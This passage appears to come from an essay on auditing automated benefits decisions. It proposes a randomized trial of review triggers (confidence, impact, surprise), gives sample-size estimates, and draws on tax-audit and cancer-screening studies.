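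Two other studies show how to get more from each audit. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), people checked 200 of a language model's answers to estimate its accuracy. Dividing the checks equally among confidence levels gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, while dividing them in proportion to the number of answers at each level gave 2.5. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studied wildlife records that determine payments for protecting biodiversity. Its system sends experts the records that are most doubtful and would most change the payment. It needed less expert time than methods that ignored the payment, and still produces a valid estimate of the overall error rate. A benefits office could audit more of the unflagged decisions that involve large sums, as long as it recorded each decision's chance of selection and weighted the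 results accordingly.

### A trial of the triggers

A trial could replace the invented figures with measured ones. Before each batch, the office would ask everyone in it how likely they thought each outcome was, and record the software's confidence and the amount at stake. It would then assign each decision at random to one of five groups. Three groups would each use one trigger (confidence, impact or surprise), the fourth would combine confidence with impact, and the fifth would use all three. Each group would get the same number of reviews, and reviewers wouldn't know which trigger had chosen a case.

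In every group, staff would also fully review a random sample of decisions, including some no trigger flagged. Two people would decide each of these cases separately, without seeing the software's answer or the claimant's forecast. The sample would show how often right and wrong decisions surprise people, whether surprise overlaps with low confidence, and how many errors each trigger missed.

A random sample can also test rules that nobody has tried. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, estimated what an audit of each taxpayer would achieve, using years when Pakistan chose income tax audits completely at random. They then compared their own rules with those the tax authority had used in other years.

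Random assignment is still necessary because people react to a trigger. Senegal's tax authority let inspectors choose half of a year's audits and an algorithm choose the other half. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. A test on old records would not have shown that staff would skip more of the algorithm's cases. The benefits trial should therefore count every case a trigger selects, including those that reviewers never open. The Senegal study also included a random comparison for its shorter audits. Inspectors chose 45% of these, a risk score chose 45%, and 10% were chosen at random (*How To Target Enforcement*, 2021).

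Claimants may react too, by forecasting better results than they really expect. To test this, the office could ask everyone in the groups that use surprise for a forecast, but tell only half of them that an unexpected result may lead to a review. If that half gave much more optimistic forecasts, the difference would be a measure of feigned surprise.

The office should settle the details of each rule before the trial begins. Chatrath and colleagues recommend choosing a review policy on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on another. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise warn that an audit cannot validate a rule that somebody adjusted after seeing the results.

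Under the invented figures, the trial would need about 900 reviews per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing surprise from confidence by the share of reviews that find an error. Testing whether surprise adds to confidence and impact would take roughly 2,350 reviews in each of the two groups compared, because the expected difference is small: 500 reviews chosen using all three signals find about 79 wrongly stopped payments, compared with 65 using only confidence and impact. Each group would need nearly five batches' worth of reviews, so all five groups would take about two years if the office processes one batch a month, though several offices could share the work.

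Follow-up should continue after the last review. The MASAI researchers counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those the radiologists missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer in the group whose radiologists used the software. That difference could be due to chance, though the trial was designed only to show that the software was no worse. A benefits office could wait a year and count the appeals, repaid debts and corrected awards among decisions that nobody reviewed. The man who expected his wrongful refusal might never appear in that count, so the random sample would have to find people like him.
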